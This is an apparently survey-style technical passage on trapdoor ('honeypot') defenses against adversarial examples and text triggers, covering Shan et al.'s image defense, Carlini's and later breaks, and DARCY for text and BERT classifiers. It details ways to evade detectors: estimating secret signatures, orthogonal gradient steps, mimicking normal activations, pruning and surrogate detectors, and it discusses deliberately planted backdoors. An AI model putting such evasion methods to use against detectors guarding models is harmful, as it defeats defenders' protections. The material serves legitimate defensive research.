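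At a false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. Planting the trapdoors lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, even with 1,283 of them in the face classifier. The trapdoors clearly made the altered images detectable. In a traffic-sign classifier without one, altered and ordinary images produced activations about equally similar to the trapdoor pattern's.

When attacks made the classifier very confident, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality caught fewer than 2% of altered images, while the trapdoor detector still caught at least 97%. An ordinary attack that searches harder for low loss is more likely to end up in the trapdoor, where the loss is lowest, and so to be detected.

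Shan and colleagues then tried to defeat their own defense. Most of their attempts remove the trapdoor from a copy of the classifier, attack the copy, and use the resulting images on the original:

- Pruning rarely used neurons cost the copy more than 32 points of accuracy, and fewer than 5% of the images fooled the original.
- Retraining the copy to ignore a trapdoor whose exact pattern the attacker knows worked on the copy. The detector caught only 7.4% of the images built on the traffic-sign copy. But at most 6.7% of such images fooled the original classifier, over all attacks and datasets.
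- Starting from the classifier as it was before the trapdoor went in did even worse, with a success rate of 3% or less.
- An attacker without access to the classifier's internals can train a substitute on its answers. The substitute acquired the trapdoor too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the images built on it.

One check for obfuscated gradients is to test whether adversarial images made against an undefended copy of a classifier also fool the defended one. These images failed to fool the trapdoored classifier, because adding the trapdoor had changed it so much that it no longer shared the copy's weaknesses. Their failure is therefore little evidence about the weaknesses the trapdoored classifier does have, which an attacker can look for directly.

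### Carlini's search away from the signature

After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense, and Shan and colleagues gave him their code. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack he finished developing two and a half hours after first opening the code.

Carlini's initial version assumes that the attacker knows the signature. It adds a penalty for resembling the signature to the attacker's objective:

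$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \; - \; \lambda \cos\big(h(x+\delta),\, S_\Delta\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $y$ is the correct label, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to 8 brightness levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner had used the same penalty for detection three years earlier. With $\lambda = 8$, the penalty reduced the detector's AUC to 46%, slightly worse than chance.

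Shan and colleagues had tried an objective of this form and reported an AUC of 76% against their strongest adaptive attacks. Those attacks could change the image 6.3 times as much. Carlini could not explain why the objective had failed for them. Tramèr and colleagues had found similar gaps in other defenders' adaptive tests.

With a fixed $\lambda$, the search can use its whole allowance on one goal. It may make the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label while the detector still flags the image, or evade the detector without fooling the classifier. Carlini's improved attack therefore works on one goal at a time. Each step pushes the classifier toward a wrong label if it still labels the image correctly, and otherwise reduces the image's similarity to the signature.

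The two kinds of step often point in opposite directions and undo each other. To prevent this, Carlini removes from the first kind of step whatever part would affect the similarity. With $g_x$ for the gradient of the classifier's loss and $g_d$ for the gradient of the similarity, the step becomes

$$g_x - \frac{g_d \cdot g_x}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d$$

If the classifier's loss rises fastest to the northeast and the similarity rises to the east, the attacker goes north. (The formula printed in the paper divides by $\|g_d\|\,\|g_x\|$, which gives a perpendicular step only when the two gradients are equally long or already perpendicular.)

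This attack reduced the AUC to 2%. At an FPR of 10%, the detector caught none of the altered images.

### Estimating a signature the attacker does not know

Shan and colleagues had assumed that an attacker sees the classifier but not the detector or its signatures. They treated the signature as a secret that the defender can replace by planting a new trapdoor.

However, the attacker can extract this secret from the classifier. An ordinary attack produces images whose activations resemble the signature, because the defense is designed to make that happen. Averaging the activations of many such images gives an estimate:

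$$\tilde{S} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big[h(A(x))\big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the image that an ordinary attack makes from $x$. The attacker then runs the improved attack with $\tilde{S}$ in place of $S_\Delta$. The more reliably the trapdoor catches ordinary attacks, the better this estimate should be. Planting a new trapdoor would not help for long, since the attacker can repeat the procedure on the new classifier.

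Carlini also argues more generally against using a single signature. Suppose an attacker can find two altered versions of an image whose activations are perpendicular. No signature can have a similarity above 0.71 to both, so if the detector's threshold is higher, an attacker who picks one version at random evades detection at least half the time.

### The defenders' response

Carlini's break is partial because he attacked only the basic version of the defense. Shan and colleagues had meanwhile amended it, and he left open whether a stronger attack could defeat the amended version. In their final paper, Shan and colleagues report both of his attacks, one with knowledge of the signature and one without, and test two countermeasures on MNIST.

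In one countermeasure, the defender calculates the similarity from a random 5% of the neurons and can change the selection at any time. A few neurons that respond very strongly can make an altered image look unlike the signature overall, but the image may still match it on a selection that leaves those neurons out. In earlier tests, about 900 neurons drawn at random from the later layers of the traffic-sign classifier were enough to catch more than 96% of ordinary attacks.

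The other countermeasure plants several trapdoors per label, so that the attacker has more signatures to avoid. The attacker knew how many there were.

The attack with a known signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defense. Selecting neurons at random reduced this to about 40%, and adding more trapdoors made little difference. When the attacker had to estimate the signatures, the two countermeasures together brought the success rate below 40%. Each figure is based on 50 attacks, ten on each of five classifiers, so chance alone could move it by about 14 points in either direction. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and acknowledge that both attacks "effectively break" the basic defense.

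Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) broke a CIFAR-10 version of the defense that included the random selection, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, which Carlini co-wrote. They generalized Carlini's alternating search and removed from each kind of step the part that conflicted with the other. Each attack also had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error.

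At an FPR of 5%, 100% of the attacks succeeded, compared with the 2% that the defenders had reported. Even at an FPR of 50%, which would make the classifier useless, the success rate was 92% to 93% according to the attack paper's results table, or above 99.9% according to its text. At this setting, alternating between the two goals without removing the conflicting part of each step succeeded only 51% to 63% of the time.

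Bryniarski and colleagues had to convert the classifier to different software, which could have damaged the defense. But the converted detector still had an AUC of 99.4% against a simple attack, and the original defenders confirmed that the new images evaded their own detector.

### Steering toward ordinary images

Carlini's attack makes an image as unlike the signature as possible. An AUC of 2% means that altered images were less similar to the signature than ordinary ones in 98% of comparisons. A defender could in principle also flag unusually low similarity, but the attacker could respond by stopping the alterations earlier.

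In 2021, He, Zhu and colleagues, in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, avoided this problem by giving the search a destination. Their attack steers an image toward the average activations of ordinary images from the target class. In a preparation phase, the attacker also queries the detector with altered images and collects those it flags. The search then moves away from these examples, so the attacker doesn't need to know a signature. With $\mu_L$ for the average activations of ordinary images in the target class, $a_j$ for the flagged examples and $D$ for a measure of distance, the objective has roughly the form

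$$\min_\delta \; D\big(h(x+\delta),\, \mu_L\big) \; - \; \lambda \sum_j D\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(a_j)\big)$$

Another constraint keeps the activations within the range found among ordinary images of that class. Without it, the second term could push the image far from both the flagged examples and everything else, making it conspicuous again.

He and colleagues call this a black-box attack on the defense and report that it circumvented the detector in several configurations and variants. Peng and colleagues later cited it as the inspiration for IndisUAT, their attack on DARCY.

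Aiming for the activations of a typical stop sign also removes much of the conflict that Carlini had to manage, because the classifier's final layer calculates the label from the same activations that the detector examines. If an altered image has those activations, the classifier labels it a stop sign and the detector does not flag it. In the invented example, an altered speed-limit sign with activations of (5, 2, 0) gets the label "stop sign" but has a similarity of only 0.12 to the signature.

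Imitating normal data works less well for an attacker who has to act before the defender trains the classifier. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) plants shortcuts to defend against poisoned training data. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker optimized the poisoned images to have activations close to those of clean ones. The backdoor succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defense and 1.9% with it. The defense probably worked, according to the paper, because the resemblance did not carry over to a classifier trained without the attacker's objective. By contrast, an attacker facing a trapdoor works on the finished classifier and can check the resemblance directly.

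Carlini's attack and the one by He and colleagues exploit the same gap in the trapdoor defense. Training adds a shortcut to the classifier and gives the detector a signature for it, but the classifier's natural weaknesses remain and have no signature. The detector flags only activations close to the signature, so an altered image passes if it reaches the target label through activations like those of normal data. Lowering the detection threshold cannot fix this, because the detector would then also reject genuine images of the target class.

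## How DARCY plants trapdoors in a text classifier

In 2021, Le and colleagues adapted trapdoors from images to text with DARCY, short for "Defending universAl tRigger's attaCk with honeYpot". An image trapdoor can be a square of random noise that the classifier doesn't associate with any label before training. A text classifier accepts only words from its vocabulary and already associates many of them with a label, so the defender has to choose trapdoors more carefully.

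DARCY protects each label separately. In the paper's example, a classifier sorts texts into positive and negative, and the defender chooses "queen" and "gambit" as trapdoors for the positive label. The defender trains the classifier to label negative texts positive whenever they contain "queen gambit", then trains a small second network to recognize the classifier's response to those words. An attacker who wants negative texts to pass as positive should then find "queen gambit", or something close to it, before finding a natural trigger. *Researchers Present Cybersecurity Model at NLP Conference* (Warner, 2021) quotes Thai Le on the aim: "We try to make the attacking job very easy for them".

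### Choosing the words

A word that contradicts the label it protects makes a poor trapdoor. If the defender plants "awful" for the positive label, the planted texts teach the classifier that "awful" means positive, while ordinary reviews teach it the opposite. Le and colleagues therefore want words that already move texts away from the other labels, a requirement they call fidelity. With $h(x)$ for the output of the classifier's last layer and $C_{L'}$ for its average over texts with label $L'$, a trapdoor $w$ for label $L$ should minimize

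$$\sum_{x:\; y \neq L} \; \sum_{L' \neq L} \cos\big(h(w \oplus x),\, C_{L'}\big)$$

In an invented example, the last layer outputs one number for negative and one for positive, and the average output for negative texts is (4, 1). Adding "awful" to these texts shifts the average to (5, 1), which has a cosine similarity of almost 1 to the original average. Adding "queen" shifts it to (3, 3), with a similarity of 0.86, so "queen" is the better trapdoor for the positive label.

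The fidelity loss favors words that already work as weak triggers. DARCY therefore tends to strengthen an existing weakness rather than create a new one, which should make the attacker's search more likely to find the trapdoor.

The second requirement, robustness, calls for several trapdoors per label. An attacker who discovers one trapdoor can avoid it, but avoiding five or ten is harder. Le and colleagues call the number per label $K$.

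More trapdoors also raise the risk of conflicts between labels. If "queen" protects the positive label and "princess" the negative one, the classifier has to react in opposite ways to two words with similar embeddings. The third requirement, class-awareness, therefore keeps trapdoors for the same label close together and trapdoors for different labels apart. With $e_w$ for the embedding of a word and $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, the limits are

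$$d(e_w, e_{w'}) \le \alpha \;\; \text{(same label)}, \qquad d(e_w, e_{w'}) \ge \beta \;\; \text{(different labels)}$$

Suitable distances depend on the embeddings, so in practice Le and colleagues set both limits by counting neighboring words, and they recommend at least 3,000. The MR film reviews contain about 19,000 different words, so "close together" only means within the nearest sixth of the vocabulary.

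The limit $\beta$ is more restrictive. Five trapdoors scattered across the vocabulary could rule out up to 15,000 of the 19,000 words for the other label. If a label's trapdoors are close together, the sets of words they rule out overlap, which leaves more words for the other label.

### The greedy search

Checking every possible set of trapdoors would take far too long. DARCY uses a greedy search, which picks one word at a time and never revisits a choice:

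1. Train the classifier for one epoch, meaning one pass over the training texts.
2. For each label, average the classifier's last-layer outputs over the texts with that label.
3. Take one label and collect the words within $\alpha$ of the trapdoors it already has. Remove any word within $\beta$ of another label's trapdoors.
4. Draw a random sample of 300 of the remaining words.
5. Attach each sampled word to the texts with other labels, average the new outputs, and add up the similarities between this average and the averages for the other labels.
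6. Keep the word with the lowest total as a trapdoor.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the next label. When every label has a new trapdoor, start another round, until each label has $K$ of them.

In the example, the first round might choose "queen" for the positive label, and the second might find "gambit" among its neighbors.

Step 1 trains the classifier for only one epoch because a fully trained classifier might be too rigid to learn the trapdoors. The classifier still needs that epoch, because an untrained one could not show which words push texts toward which label, and its decisions would still change a great deal later.

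Le and colleagues describe the sample of 300 words as about 10% of the vocabulary, but for MR it is less than 2%. The search will therefore usually miss the best word, but it has a 95% chance of sampling at least one word from the best 1%. That is probably good enough, because training will strengthen the trapdoor.

The printed pseudocode starts the best total at 0, but it should start at a large number. The search replaces the best total only when a candidate's total is at or below it. If all similarities are positive, no candidate qualifies, and the search returns the first sampled word, which is effectively a random choice.

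The code that Le, Park and Lee published with the paper, *ACL2021 DARCY HoneypotDefenseNLP* (2021), does not seem to have this fault. It includes the log of a run on MR with two trapdoors per label. The search chose "unfunny" and "soulless" for the negative label and "bourne" and "masterful" for the positive one. Three of the four words fit their label, as the fidelity loss requires.

For the positive label on SST, the paper lists "hard-to-swallow", "as-nasty" and "overmanipulative" among the trapdoors, and for the negative label it lists "well-made". These examples contradict the fidelity requirement, so the column headings are probably swapped.

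### Planting the trapdoors

The defender now copies some of the texts that have other labels, attaches the trapdoors, and gives the copies the protected label. "This movie is such a waste!" becomes "queen gambit this movie is such a waste!" with the label "positive". The classifier trains on the original texts and the planted ones together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}}(\theta)$$

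The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the planted texts count. For one protected label $L$ with trapdoors $S^*_L$, and with every text from the other labels copied, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i:\; y_i \neq L} \log f_\theta(S^*_L \oplus x_i)_L$$

This is the attacker's objective with the trapdoors in place of the trigger. The defender chooses the trapdoor words first, then adjusts the weights to make the sum small. When the attacker later keeps those weights fixed and searches for words that make the same sum small, "queen gambit" is already a solution.

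If the classifier gives negative texts with "queen gambit" a 99% probability of being positive, the attacker's average loss is about 0.01. A natural trigger that raises that probability to only 90% has a loss of about 0.11, so a search that compares the two keeps the trapdoor.

The attacker's search may never make that comparison, though. Training lowers the loss at the trapdoor but does not directly control the gradient at the attacker's starting point, so the search's linear estimate may leave "queen" off its list of candidates. Natural triggers can already cut accuracy on MR to below 2%, which leaves a trapdoor little room to do better. As with images, only experiments can show how often the search ends at the trapdoor.

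The published log shows two such searches. The search for the negative label started from the random word "lust" and ended at "soulless accumulate". The search for the positive label started from "pegs" and ended at "masterful masterful". Both triggers contain a trapdoor, but neither matches the planted pair.

The trapdoor ratio, $\varepsilon$, is the share of texts from other labels that the defender copies. At $\varepsilon = 1$, every negative text appears once in its original form and once with "queen gambit" added and the label changed to "positive". At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one in ten negative texts has a planted copy. In the run on MR, the defender added 768 planted texts to about 7,700 ordinary ones.

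A higher ratio strengthens the trapdoor but lengthens training. It can also harm the detector, which may memorize the exact trapdoors instead of learning to recognize similar triggers. Le and colleagues found that a ratio of 0.15 or less generally works well, although 0.1 is the only value they list in that range. The weight $\gamma$ made little difference for convolutional classifiers and BERT, but recurrent classifiers did better when it was 0.75 or less.

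### Catching what the search finds

The second network, the detector, receives the output of the classifier's last layer and returns the probability $g$ that the text contains a trigger. Its training texts are ordinary texts $x$ and planted texts $x'$:

$$\min_g \; -\sum_{x} \log\big(1 - g(x)\big) - \sum_{x'} \log g(x')$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the two cases the wrong way around, which would train the detector to give harmless texts a high probability.)

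The detector responds to the classifier's reaction to a text. Searching the text for the phrase "queen gambit" would be simpler, but the attacker's search may end at a neighboring phrase such as "king gambit", which an exact match would miss even though its similar embedding could cause the same reaction. Searching for each trapdoor word separately would catch more triggers, but would also flag every honest review that uses a trapdoor word such as "masterful". The classifier's reaction should be much weaker when such a word appears in an ordinary sentence, helped by the clean part of the training loss, in which ordinary texts that contain a trapdoor word keep their correct labels.

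DARCY needs only this one network, whereas the image version by Shan and colleagues needs a signature and a threshold for each trapdoor. In the published log, the detector's 2,457 training texts fall into groups of 1,229, 614 and 614. These appear to be the harmless texts and one group of planted texts for each label, so about half of the texts contain trapdoors.

Unlike detectors that remove one word at a time, DARCY's detector adds very little computation for each incoming text because it uses the output of the last layer, which the classifier computes anyway.

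### Choosing words at random

Le and colleagues compared the greedy search with a random choice of trapdoors. They planted one trapdoor per label in recurrent classifiers, with ratios of 1 and 0.1. Results were stable at both ratios with greedy trapdoors, but with random ones the classifier sometimes failed to learn its ordinary task properly, especially on MR and SJ at the higher ratio.

The conflict between planted and ordinary texts could explain this. A random search may pick "awful" for the positive label. At a ratio of 1, half of the negative reviews the classifier sees are then relabeled as positive because of "awful". At a ratio of 0.1, there are too few planted texts to do much damage.

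Le and colleagues used only the lower ratio in later comparisons, to be fair to random trapdoors. The greedy search is therefore most clearly useful for keeping the classifier accurate. The researchers left AG News out of this comparison because it required too much computation.

### Running time and clean accuracy

DARCY takes little time to set up. Searching for five trapdoors per label took about 14 seconds on MR, which has two labels, and 96 seconds on AG News, which has four labels and a larger vocabulary (the paper gives both 71,000 and 91,000 words). Training the detector took another 2 seconds on MR and 69 seconds on AG News at a ratio of 0.1. These times come from a machine with one Titan Xp graphics card.

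The search time grows in proportion to the number of trapdoors and the number of labels, and slightly faster than the size of the vocabulary:

$$O\big(K \, |C| \, |V| \log |V|\big)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of labels and $|V|$ the number of words. For a task with hundreds of labels, Le and colleagues suggest letting labels with similar meanings share trapdoors.

The effect on clean texts is harder to determine. The table compares F1 scores on these texts before and after planting five trapdoors per label. When labels are evenly balanced, F1 is usually close to accuracy.

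| Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 76.5 → 78.0 | 78.9 → 77.3 | 84.7 → 84.2 |
| SJ | 88.5 → 89.8 | 90.1 → 89.6 | 95.8 → 96.0 |
| SST | 84.4 → 82.6 | 81.1 → 79.3 | 93.5 → 93.9 |
| AG News | 91.0 → 89.9 | 89.6 → 88.8 | 93.2 → 93.3 |

In Le and colleagues' own figures, DARCY lowered F1 by an average of about 0.4 points with five trapdoors and 0.9 points with one. Yet they report an average improvement of 0.34%, which they attribute to the additional training texts. Four of the twelve classifiers in their table lost more than a point, although they state in the abstract that the change is no more than 1%.

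Most of these differences are too small to interpret. In another of the paper's tables, the unprotected recurrent classifier scores 79.0 on SST instead of 84.4. If scores can differ by five points between sets of runs with no change to the defense, a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The convolutional classifiers are the most likely to have become worse, because their scores fell on all four datasets.

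Peng and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply as a defender adds more trapdoors, and that 50 trapdoors reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy by 34.64%. DARCY's formula puts all of a label's trapdoors in every planted text. A film review in MR has about 20 words, so a planted review with 50 trapdoors would consist mostly of trapdoors. Planting only a few in each text might do less damage, but neither paper reports trying it.

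### A backdoor planted by the owner

DARCY's defender trains the classifier exactly as an attacker planting a backdoor would, but for a different purpose. Shan and colleagues explain, for images, that an attacker uses a backdoor to cause errors with a known trigger, while a defender uses a trapdoor to keep attackers from finding natural weaknesses.

The trapdoor is still a working backdoor. Anyone who learns of "queen gambit" can use it to make the classifier call a negative text positive, unless the detector catches it. The defender therefore has to run the classifier and detector together. A company that shared the classifier alone would distribute a model with a deliberately planted weakness. If the detector misses the trapdoor, users are worse off than if the defender had done nothing.

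The choice of trapdoor words can also cause harm without an attacker. Le and colleagues warn that the search might pick up social biases in the training data and use them as trapdoors. For example, the name of an ethnic group might already push a filter for abusive comments toward labeling harmless comments "abusive". The fidelity loss would favor this word, and planting it would train the filter to react to it even more strongly. Le and colleagues recommend restricting the search further to prevent this, but DARCY does not include any such restrictions.

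### Removing trapdoors by pruning

Attackers can try to remove the trapdoors from a copy of the classifier, just as an owner would try to remove a hostile backdoor. Le and colleagues argue that existing tools for finding backdoors would not help attackers much. Tools for images work poorly when most labels have a trapdoor, and tools for text either need the training data, which an attacker may not have, or do not apply to trapdoors.

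Le and colleagues also tested pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. The premise is that a network may store a backdoor in parts it hardly uses for ordinary inputs. The table shows the clean F1 and the detector's AUC after pruning a convolutional classifier. The unpruned scores are for five trapdoors per label. They do not state how many trapdoors the pruned classifiers had, but their reported average loss of 30.5% roughly matches these scores.

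| Dataset | F1, no pruning | F1 / AUC, 20% of weights removed | F1 / AUC, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 77.3 | 64.9 / 99.3 | 51.3 / 91.9 |
| SJ | 89.6 | 80.0 / 99.2 | 82.6 / 99.4 |
| SST | 79.3 | 37.3 / 68.2 | 66.6 / 50.3 |
| AG News | 88.8 | 17.1 / 98.5 | 11.9 / 87.3 |

On three of the four datasets, pruning damaged the classifier more than it damaged the defense. With half the weights removed, detection AUC on these datasets still averaged 93%. The clearest case is SJ, where the classifier remained usable and the detector worked almost perfectly, so the trapdoors evidently did not depend on the small weights.

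The AG News result is less informative. If F1 is averaged over the labels, a classifier that gave every text the same label would score about 10 on four balanced labels. The pruned classifier scored 11.9, which is barely better, so an attacker would have little use for it.

Pruning succeeded on SST. Removing half the weights left the detector no better than chance, while the classifier still had an F1 of 66.6, well above the score of about 33 expected from always predicting the same label in a two-label task. Removing only a fifth of the weights hurt the classifier far more, which suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run and that the SST result may not be typical.

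The pruned copy could help an attacker find triggers even if it classifies poorly. The attacker would then have to use those triggers against the original classifier, which the website would still run. Le and colleagues report the AUC after pruning but not whether triggers found on a pruned copy fool the original. In tests by Shan and colleagues, few images built on a pruned copy fooled the original, but text triggers may carry over more easily, as they often do between classifiers.

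## How DARCY fared as attackers learned more about it

Besides pruning, Le and colleagues tested DARCY against trigger searches by six attackers, who differ in what they know and how they search. The table lists the attackers by their names in the paper.

| Attacker | Has the classifier's weights | Knows about the trapdoors | Has the detector | Skips the best candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Yes | No | No | No |
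| Black-box | No | No | No | No |
| Advanced | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Advanced adaptive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the novice searches a classifier that already contains the trapdoors, so none of these is a fixed-trigger test.

The experiments cover convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers on the MR, SJ, SST and AG News datasets. For datasets without a standard split, Le and colleagues used 80% of the texts for training, 10% for the attacker's search and 10% for testing. Each search started from random words, such as "gem queen shoe", instead of "the the the". The results are averages over as few as three runs, so one bad run could noticeably change a figure.

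### An attacker who ignores the defense

The novice runs the original trigger search without knowing that the classifier contains trapdoors. The table shows the TPR and FPR, in percent, for one and five trapdoors per label.

| Dataset | Recurrent, 1 | Recurrent, 5 | Convolutional, 1 | Convolutional, 5 | BERT, 1 | BERT, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 100.0 / 0.2 | 99.5 / 1.0 | 97.3 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 1.1 | 84.0 / 3.9 | 100.0 / 4.0 |
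| SJ | 99.2 / 0.3 | 96.0 / 1.2 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 100.0 / 1.5 | 100.0 / 6.1 | 100.0 / 6.2 |
| SST | 99.9 / 6.8 | 100.0 / 0.8 | 96.7 / 0.4 | 99.3 / 2.4 | 83.6 / 1.6 | 100.0 / 1.6 |
| AG News | 99.8 / 5.4 | 99.8 / 6.8 | 99.7 / 2.0 | 100.0 / 11.0 | 78.7 / 0.1 | 95.4 / 0.1 |

With five trapdoors, the detector caught at least 95% of triggered texts in every case. One trapdoor was enough for recurrent and convolutional classifiers, but for BERT, using five clearly improved detection on three of the four datasets.

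The false positive rates are higher than the paper's summary suggests. In their introduction, Le and colleagues report a TPR over 99% and an FPR under 2% "in most cases". With five trapdoors, seven of the twelve classifiers have an FPR under 2%, and only five meet both conditions. The paper also gives the average FPR as less than 1%, but the average in its table is 3.1% with five trapdoors and 2.3% with one.

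The worst case is the convolutional classifier on AG News, where increasing the number of trapdoors from one to five raised the false positive rate from 2% to 11%. If 100 of 10,000 news articles contained a trigger, the detector with five trapdoors would flag all 100, along with 1,089 harmless articles.

When Peng and colleagues ran the original search against DARCY with five trapdoors, they found far more false alarms than Le and colleagues had. TPRs ranged from 85% to 100%, but the FPR averaged 16% and reached 41.3% for the recurrent classifier on AG News. Only BERT on SST had an FPR below 7%. Its TPR, FPR and AUC are identical to those Le and colleagues report for the advanced attacker, so Peng and colleagues may have copied them. The two teams may have got different results because they used different settings for the trapdoors or the detector.

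All the protection comes from the detector, because the trapdoors do not make the classifier harder to fool. In the run that Le and colleagues published with their code, the search found two triggers, which left a convolutional classifier with accuracies of 0% and 0.2% on the reviews they targeted. The detector recognized these triggers with AUCs of 96.5% and 97.7%.

### The fake-news detector

Le and colleagues also tried DARCY on the fake-news detector described earlier, a convolutional classifier trained on more than 4,000 articles. A three-token trigger at the end of each article had cut the detector's accuracy from 75% to 16% or less. With three trapdoors, DARCY caught "up to 99%" of these attacks on average. The defender did not need to assume that the trigger comes at the end.

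This result covers only the original search, and the paper reports no false positive rate for it. A news site would need that rate, since each false alarm could block or delay a genuine article.

Le and colleagues also checked whether the trigger made articles harder to read. They asked 78 people to spend at least a minute on an article and rate its readability from 1 to 10. They then calculated the Gunning fog index, which estimates reading difficulty from sentence length and the share of long words.

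| Article length | Fog index, before → after | Human rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 12 → 13 | 7.5 → 7.8 |
| 100 words | 16 → 17 | 8.2 → 7.5 |
| 250 words | 23 → 23 | 7.4 → 7.4 |
| 500 words | 26 → 26 | 7.4 → 7.0 |

The trigger made little difference to the fog index or the human ratings. The fog index is a weak test here, because three extra words barely change an article's average sentence length. The human ratings are more informative, but a reader can find an article easy to read and still notice three odd words at the end.

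### Attacking through a copy of the classifier

The black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's weights, so it trains a copy on the classifier's answers, searches the copy for triggers, and uses them on the original. Le and colleagues tested this attack on convolutional classifiers to see whether the copy would also learn the trapdoors.

The next table shows, in percent, the original classifier's accuracy under this attack and the detector's AUC. For comparison, the last column gives the AUC against the novice, with five trapdoors.

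| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | AUC, triggers from the copy | AUC, novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 4.6 | 74.2 | 99.4 |
| SJ | 0.3 | 87.2 | 99.2 |
| SST | 19.8 | 58.8 | 98.5 |
| AG News | 55.9 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

The attacker with the least access was much harder to detect than the novice. On SST, triggers from the copy fooled the classifier on about 80% of texts, and the detector was only slightly better than chance. Le and colleagues conclude that the trapdoors carry over to some degree on every dataset except SST. They don't state how many trapdoors the classifiers had in this test, but the number can't explain why this attacker was harder to detect, because the detector's AUC against the novice was at least 97.6% even with one trapdoor.

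A likely reason is that the copy learns from the classifier's predictions on ordinary texts. Trapdoor words are rare in these texts and should affect the predictions only weakly, so the predictions contain little evidence of the trapdoors. Many predictions do reflect natural associations between words and labels. The copy therefore has the natural weaknesses but only a faint version of the trapdoors, and a search on it tends to find natural triggers. In the image experiments by Shan and colleagues, however, the copy did acquire the trapdoor.

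The figures above are for trapdoors chosen by the method that the paper's table labels "adaptive". The table also has results for "random" trapdoors. "Adaptive" probably refers to DARCY's greedy search, since DARCY "adaptively searches" for trapdoors according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020). If so, greedy trapdoors were easier to detect through the copy on three datasets, while random ones did better on MR, with an AUC of 85.3%.

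Le and colleagues caution that the outcome depends heavily on the dataset and on how well the attacker copies the classifier. A better copy might reproduce more of the trapdoors, which would make the attacker's triggers easier to catch.

### Skipping the best candidates

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can avoid the trapdoors more directly. A strong trapdoor should rank near the top of the search's list of candidate words, so the advanced attacker ignores the 20 best and chooses among the rest. An attacker could do this without knowing about DARCY, just by suspecting that the best candidates are traps.

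The table shows the TPR and FPR against this attacker, in percent. It includes SelfATK, the detector the defender trains on triggers from a few of their own searches.

| Classifier and dataset | SelfATK | DARCY, 1 trapdoor | DARCY, 5 trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, MR | 85.1 / 0.6 | 50.4 / 0.8 | 87.6 / 2.9 |
| Recurrent, SJ | 69.3 / 8.0 | 43.9 / 0.6 | 87.9 / 2.4 |
| Recurrent, SST | 35.9 / 3.7 | 39.6 / 0.2 | 89.4 / 3.2 |
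| Recurrent, AG News | 83.1 / 6.2 | 88.4 / 80.4 | 99.8 / 9.3 |
| Convolutional, MR | 40.0 / 0.4 | 47 / 0.4 | 85.5 / 3.2 |
| Convolutional, SJ | 46.0 / 0.5 | 46.6 / 4.9 | 92.0 / 4.3 |
| Convolutional, SST | 23.8 / 0.2 | 19.6 / 0.9 | 71.5 / 5.4 |
| Convolutional, AG News | 69.4 / 8.0 | 85.5 / 19.0 | 99.9 / 14.7 |
| BERT, MR | 95.2 / 4.1 | 50.7 / 3.9 | 85.3 / 4.0 |
| BERT, SJ | 94.0 / 6.2 | 41.0 / 6.1 | 100.0 / 6.2 |
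| BERT, SST | 82.5 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 89.4 / 1.6 |
| BERT, AG News | 84.0 / 0.1 | 40.7 / 0.1 | 94.0 / 0.1 |

A single trapdoor no longer protected the classifier. For BERT on SST, the detector flagged 1.6% of triggered texts and 1.6% of harmless ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. One trapdoor had a lower AUC than SelfATK for nine of the twelve classifiers.

Five trapdoors still caught 90% of triggered texts on average and 71.5% in the worst case, the convolutional classifier on SST. Five may work better than one because the attacker skips only 20 candidates, and more than 20 are trapdoors or words similar to them. With one trapdoor, most of the remaining candidates are probably natural trigger words.

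SelfATK outperformed DARCY with five trapdoors only for BERT on MR, where it caught 95.2% of triggered texts and DARCY caught 85.3%, with nearly the same FPR. For the recurrent classifier on MR, the two had the same AUC because DARCY's slightly higher TPR came with more false alarms. SelfATK generally did well for BERT but poorly for convolutional classifiers. A defender who uses BERT could therefore get much of DARCY's protection without planting a weakness in the classifier.

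Some of the false positive rates are hard to explain. The attacker's search does not change the harmless texts, so the rate should be about the same as it was against the novice. But for the recurrent classifier on AG News with one trapdoor, it rose from 5.4% to 80.4%. An average that high means the detector failed in most of the runs, probably because something went wrong in training.

For BERT, the false positive rates of SelfATK, one trapdoor and five trapdoors agree to within 0.2 percentage points on each dataset, for both the novice and the advanced attacker. Separately trained detectors would normally differ more than that, and the paper doesn't explain the similarity.

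Skipping the best words should also weaken the attack. Le and colleagues report how often the detector caught the resulting triggers but not how often the triggers fooled the classifier, so evading one trapdoor may have lowered the attacker's success rate.

### Guessing what the detector recognizes

The adaptive attacker knows that the classifier contains trapdoors but not which words they are, and has no access to the detector. The attack builds a substitute for the detector:

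1. Run the ordinary trigger search ten times on the classifier, and treat the triggers it finds as possible trapdoors.
2. Attach these words to other texts, and train a surrogate detector on the results in the same way as the defender trained the real one.
3. Search again for a trigger that fools the classifier and that the surrogate does not flag.

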